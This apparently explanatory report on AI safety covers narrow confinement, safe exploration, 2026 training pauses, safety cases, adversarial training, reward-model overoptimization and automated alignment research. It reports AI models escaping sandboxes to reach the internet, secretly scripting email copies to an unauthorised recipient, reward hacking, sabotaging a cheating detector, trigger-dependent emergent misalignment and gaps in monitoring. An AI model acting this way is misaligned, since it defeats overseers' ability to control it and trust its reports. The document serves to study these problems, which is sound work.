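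Redundancy is more useful when the second system is of a different kind and has a simpler job. For example, a fixed rule that blocks any payment above $10,000 doesn't depend on a language model's training data. The rule will miss a wrongful payment of $9,000, but it will block a larger one regardless of the explanation that led the model to approve it.

### Confining a general model to a narrow job

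Perhaps the most promising remedy is to use narrow systems for tasks that don't require general ones. Drexler proposes building advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, instead of a single agent with broad goals. He argues that developers can constrain even an opaque system by restricting the information and resources that go in and out of it.

Suppose an airline uses a general model to handle refund requests. The model reads the customer's message and the booking, then chooses one of three outputs: approve, refuse or refer to staff. Ordinary software calculates any refund, pays no more than $200 and can do nothing else. The model might interpret the message as well as an unrestricted agent would, but it cannot email a stranger or run a program.

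This restores much of the argument for narrow systems. The airline can list the possible errors in a confusion matrix, such as approving a refund that its rules forbid. It can draw tests from past requests and have staff decide the right answers. The 3/*n* rule becomes informative again, and conformal prediction can be applied to a short list of labels. The model can also abstain by referring the case. The airline can limit its losses without predicting the model's behaviour. With 10,000 requests a day and a $200 cap, a model that approved everything could cost at most $2 million a day, and a daily limit on total payments could reduce that further.

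Having software calculate charges and refunds also removes a common source of errors. In Rabanser and colleagues' study of agents that handled airline bookings, wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent violations.

Yampolskiy and Fox describe a stricter version of the same idea for systems that may be more intelligent than the people using them. People would ask only questions with a fixed list of answers that they could check without the system's help. A scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, could ask which to try first. A bad answer would waste three years, but it could not introduce a dangerous cure, because the scientist designed both. This restriction rules out most of what people want from a general system, which is ideas they did not already have.

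Confinement limits a model's outputs much more than its inputs. Customers can still write anything, in any language, including false claims or text designed to make the model approve a refund. The model can misread an unusual request, or respond differently to two wordings of the same one. It may still distinguish tests from real use, although drawing the tests from real requests should make this harder. When the supplier replaces the underlying model, the airline has to repeat its tests. If many airlines use the same model, one successful trick may work on all of them.

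Operators also have to keep the restriction in place under commercial pressure. Staff may ask for the assistant to change bookings too, then to email customers, then to look up information online. Each addition seems small, but together they recreate the general agent. Separate services can have a similar effect when one passes its results to the next, since the chain may do things no single service could. Drexler acknowledges that avoiding unplanned agent-like behaviour in such collections needs more study, and that the services approach reduces but does not solve the problem of controlling advanced AI.

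## Training systems safely

Permissions, monitors and narrowly defined tasks limit what a finished system can do. Training needs its own safeguards, because a training run can do harm while it is running and can also produce a system that does harm later. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a classifier trained on stored X-rays can learn a dangerous shortcut without affecting anyone until a hospital uses the classifier. A robot that breaks plates during training may still end up very careful.

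### Harm during training

A classifier in training only labels stored pictures. It can make a million mistakes without changing anything outside the computer.

A robot that learns by trial and error has to act in order to learn, and some of its early attempts will be bad. Keeping those attempts harmless is called safe exploration. Researchers usually give the robot a reward *R* for doing its task and a cost *C* for doing damage, then look for the policy π (the rule for choosing actions) that solves:

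maximise E[*R*(π)] subject to E[*C*(π)] ≤ *d*

E is the average over many attempts, and *d* is the highest average cost the engineers will accept. A common method subtracts a penalty, λ × *C*, from the reward. The method raises λ when the average cost is above *d* and lowers λ when the average cost is below *d*.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, which earns a reward of 10 and causes 40 collisions, or a long route, which earns 7 and causes 10 collisions. If the penalty per collision, λ, is 0.1, both routes are worth 6 after the penalty. A robot that takes each route half the time averages 25 collisions per trip, so it meets a limit of 25 on the average even though half its trips have 40.

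Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) tested such methods in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated robots that had to complete tasks while avoiding hazards. They set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps. Algorithms that ignored unsafe steps earned the most reward but went far over the limit. Algorithms with an adjustable penalty for unsafe steps ended up near the limit but earned much less reward. A more complex method, which in theory should stay close to the limit throughout training, exceeded it.

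Even a robot that stayed exactly at that limit would take 250,000 unsafe steps in 10,000 episodes. Engineers therefore often let robots practise in a simulator, where collisions break nothing, and accept some distribution shift when the robot moves to a real room. They also need to be able to specify the harm they want to limit, which is feasible for collisions, but nobody can list all the harm that an agent with a computer might do.

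Pre-training a language model is like training a classifier, because the model only predicts stored text. Reinforcement learning with tools is different, because the model runs commands during training. Developers try to confine these commands to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but if the sandbox has a gap, the commands can affect real systems.

### Training pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned run stayed on hold while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs.

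OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run those models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, but up to an hour may have passed by then, and an agent can do a great deal in that time.

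Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks after Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that, during tests, blocks an escape attempt before the command runs. Such a classifier is harder to use in training, because if a blocked action lowered the reward, training would favour actions that the classifier misses. Anthropic therefore modified the training version to avoid rewarding evasion.

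On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, but its kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) quotes OpenAI as expecting to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

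Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws they could use to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it dealt with these flaws and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

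METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified the fixes.

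OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models only without live internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). This should make training safer, but it could create a distribution shift, because a model trained only on closed networks will first use the live internet after deployment. OpenAI accepts that the model's own aims matter more once it has broader access.

Anthropic's latest delay is to pre-training, which does not itself interact with outside systems. On 30 November, the company announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic moved staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.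 It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

### Safety cases for training runs

Developers usually write a safety case to justify releasing a system. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, though OpenAI doubts it can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

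The documents would cover how training shapes the model's aims, how the sandbox contains the model and how monitors watch it. A colleague from another team would write a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case could veto the run, 卜 reports in the Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

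By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside or outside the company. The leaders who hold a veto also work for the company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thinks full implementation would be far better than current practice, but doesn't know whether it would be enough.

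The safety of a training run is also harder to establish than that of a finished model, because the model changes during the run. Tests in the first week are only indirect evidence about the model in the fourth. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by requiring a plan to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that invalidates the safety case.

### Adversarial training

A run that harms nobody may still produce an unsafe system. For classifiers, the best-known way to make the result safer is adversarial training, which uses altered pictures as training examples. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

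min over θ of E[ max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The inner problem is to find the change δ to picture *x* that raises the loss most, with no pixel value changing by more than ε. The outer problem is to find weights θ that keep the loss low under that change. To approximate the worst change, Madry and colleagues repeated the fast gradient sign method in small steps and cut back any pixel change that exceeded ε. With seven steps, each training update takes eight gradient calculations instead of one.

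One test of adversarial training used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An ordinarily trained network classified 95.2% of clean pictures correctly, but only 3.5% of attacked ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked pictures to 45.8% but lowered it on clean pictures to 87.3%, more than doubling the error rate on clean pictures.

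The loss in accuracy has since shrunk. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues used far more computation and reached about 94% accuracy on clean pictures but only 74% under stronger attacks, even on a test much easier than ImageNet.

Adversarial training mainly protects a network against the kind of change used in training, so a network trained against faint noise can still misread a rotated picture or one with a sticker. KataGo's defences against the ring attack had the same weakness. The method also requires a known right answer, *y*. A slightly altered picture of a panda keeps the label "panda", but nobody can write down the one right answer to a request for advice.

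### Learning from people's preferences

Developers deal with this by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, and with two points more it is 88%. Reinforcement learning then uses this score as the reward. The score predicts what people would prefer, and it is most reliable for answers like those they compared. As training moves the language model towards unusual answers, the model may produce some that score well but that people would dislike.

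Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The experiment would have needed a huge number of human judgements, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained a language model to score highly on the smaller models. As this training went on, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

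The simplest way to optimise an answer is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, true quality followed the curve:

quality = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Quality starts at 0 for the original model, and α and β are fitted numbers. *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

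| Answers generated | Distance, *d* | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

For reinforcement learning, the curve was *d* × (α − β ln *d*), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked about as well as stopping training early.

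No people took part in this comparison, so it doesn't show where the peak would be for human judgement. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

For mathematics and programming, developers now rely heavily on automatic checks instead. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, because models can game them in large training runs. However, models can also game automatic checks.

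In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking. The model had been writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had exploited a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. In April, it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic admits that some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

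### How one narrow lesson can spread

Retraining the three-label classifier to call foxes dogs may also make it worse at recognising cats, but a new confusion matrix will show that. Training a general model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for code with code that contained a security hole, without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning that they expressed aims its developers did not want. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the trained model's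 rate was about 6%.

A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class gave almost no misaligned answers, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. The effect seems to depend on whether the examples show an assistant deceiving its user or helping with a legitimate request. In another version of the training examples, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when a question contained the phrase and hardly ever otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

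The size of the effect varies greatly. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) repeated the experiment with nine newer open models and found that only 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% before the training. The same year, Turner and colleagues got rates of up to 40% by training open models on other kinds of harmful advice, such as bad medical advice. The effect is therefore real, but the 20% figure is a poor predictor of the rate for another model or dataset.

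The damage can also be easy to undo. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. This retraining helps only if someone has noticed the problem, and it may not remove behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

Few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic setting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on unrelated tests of misalignment. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of their own project, in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting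 cheating.

Ordinary preference training made the model behave well in conversations but left much of the misalignment in place when it acted as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75–90% even though the model still cheated almost every time. This resembles the security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment, because permission changes what the cheating implies about the assistant. But users still get a model that cheats unless the developer also fixes the tasks.

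MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught their model how to cheat and chosen tasks where cheating worked, so we can't tell from their results how often ordinary training has this effect. Anthropic's later experiment, described in August 2026, has a similar limit, because it trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had gamed or that reviewers had found could be gamed. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

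The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that this training caused the change. It is weaker evidence about the real incidents, because Anthropic concentrated the flawed environments on purpose and another language model simulated the results of every command. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws in its environments contributed to its own incidents, but does not think cheating in training was the only cause. Its later assessment of those incidents adds that tests before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

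Training meant to make a model safer may also have side effects. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as believing, but not being certain, that the behaviour might stem from training to resist prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads).

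### Having AI systems find the repairs

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, it may also spread good behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the most encouraging evidence so far. In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking, fabrication and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and shared the results.

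A separate program scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A rise from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The program took the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only one. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

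The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a further check. When agents tried to improve on a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over in this way.

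Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of skill, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. It does show how useful it is to run many quick experiments when a computer can score the results.

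A failure can count as "mitigated" without being solved. In sycophancy runs that tested which parts of the setup mattered, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

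Another test was closer to commercial training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples raised that version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised against the same audit, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covers only these ten failures.

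Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which Anthropic's reward hacking arose. Their method also works only on failures that someone has already identified and can measure. Anthropic's tests before release missed how severe its models' misalignment was, so such agents would have had no measured failure to correct until the incidents exposed it.

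In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research that no benchmark can score, such as judging whether the overall evidence shows that the next model is safe. Even agents that aren't trying to sabotage this research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this danger.

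Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days. An automated researcher that can test a fix in half an hour can try hundreds of ideas, but if each test takes several days, it can try only a few. They warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.
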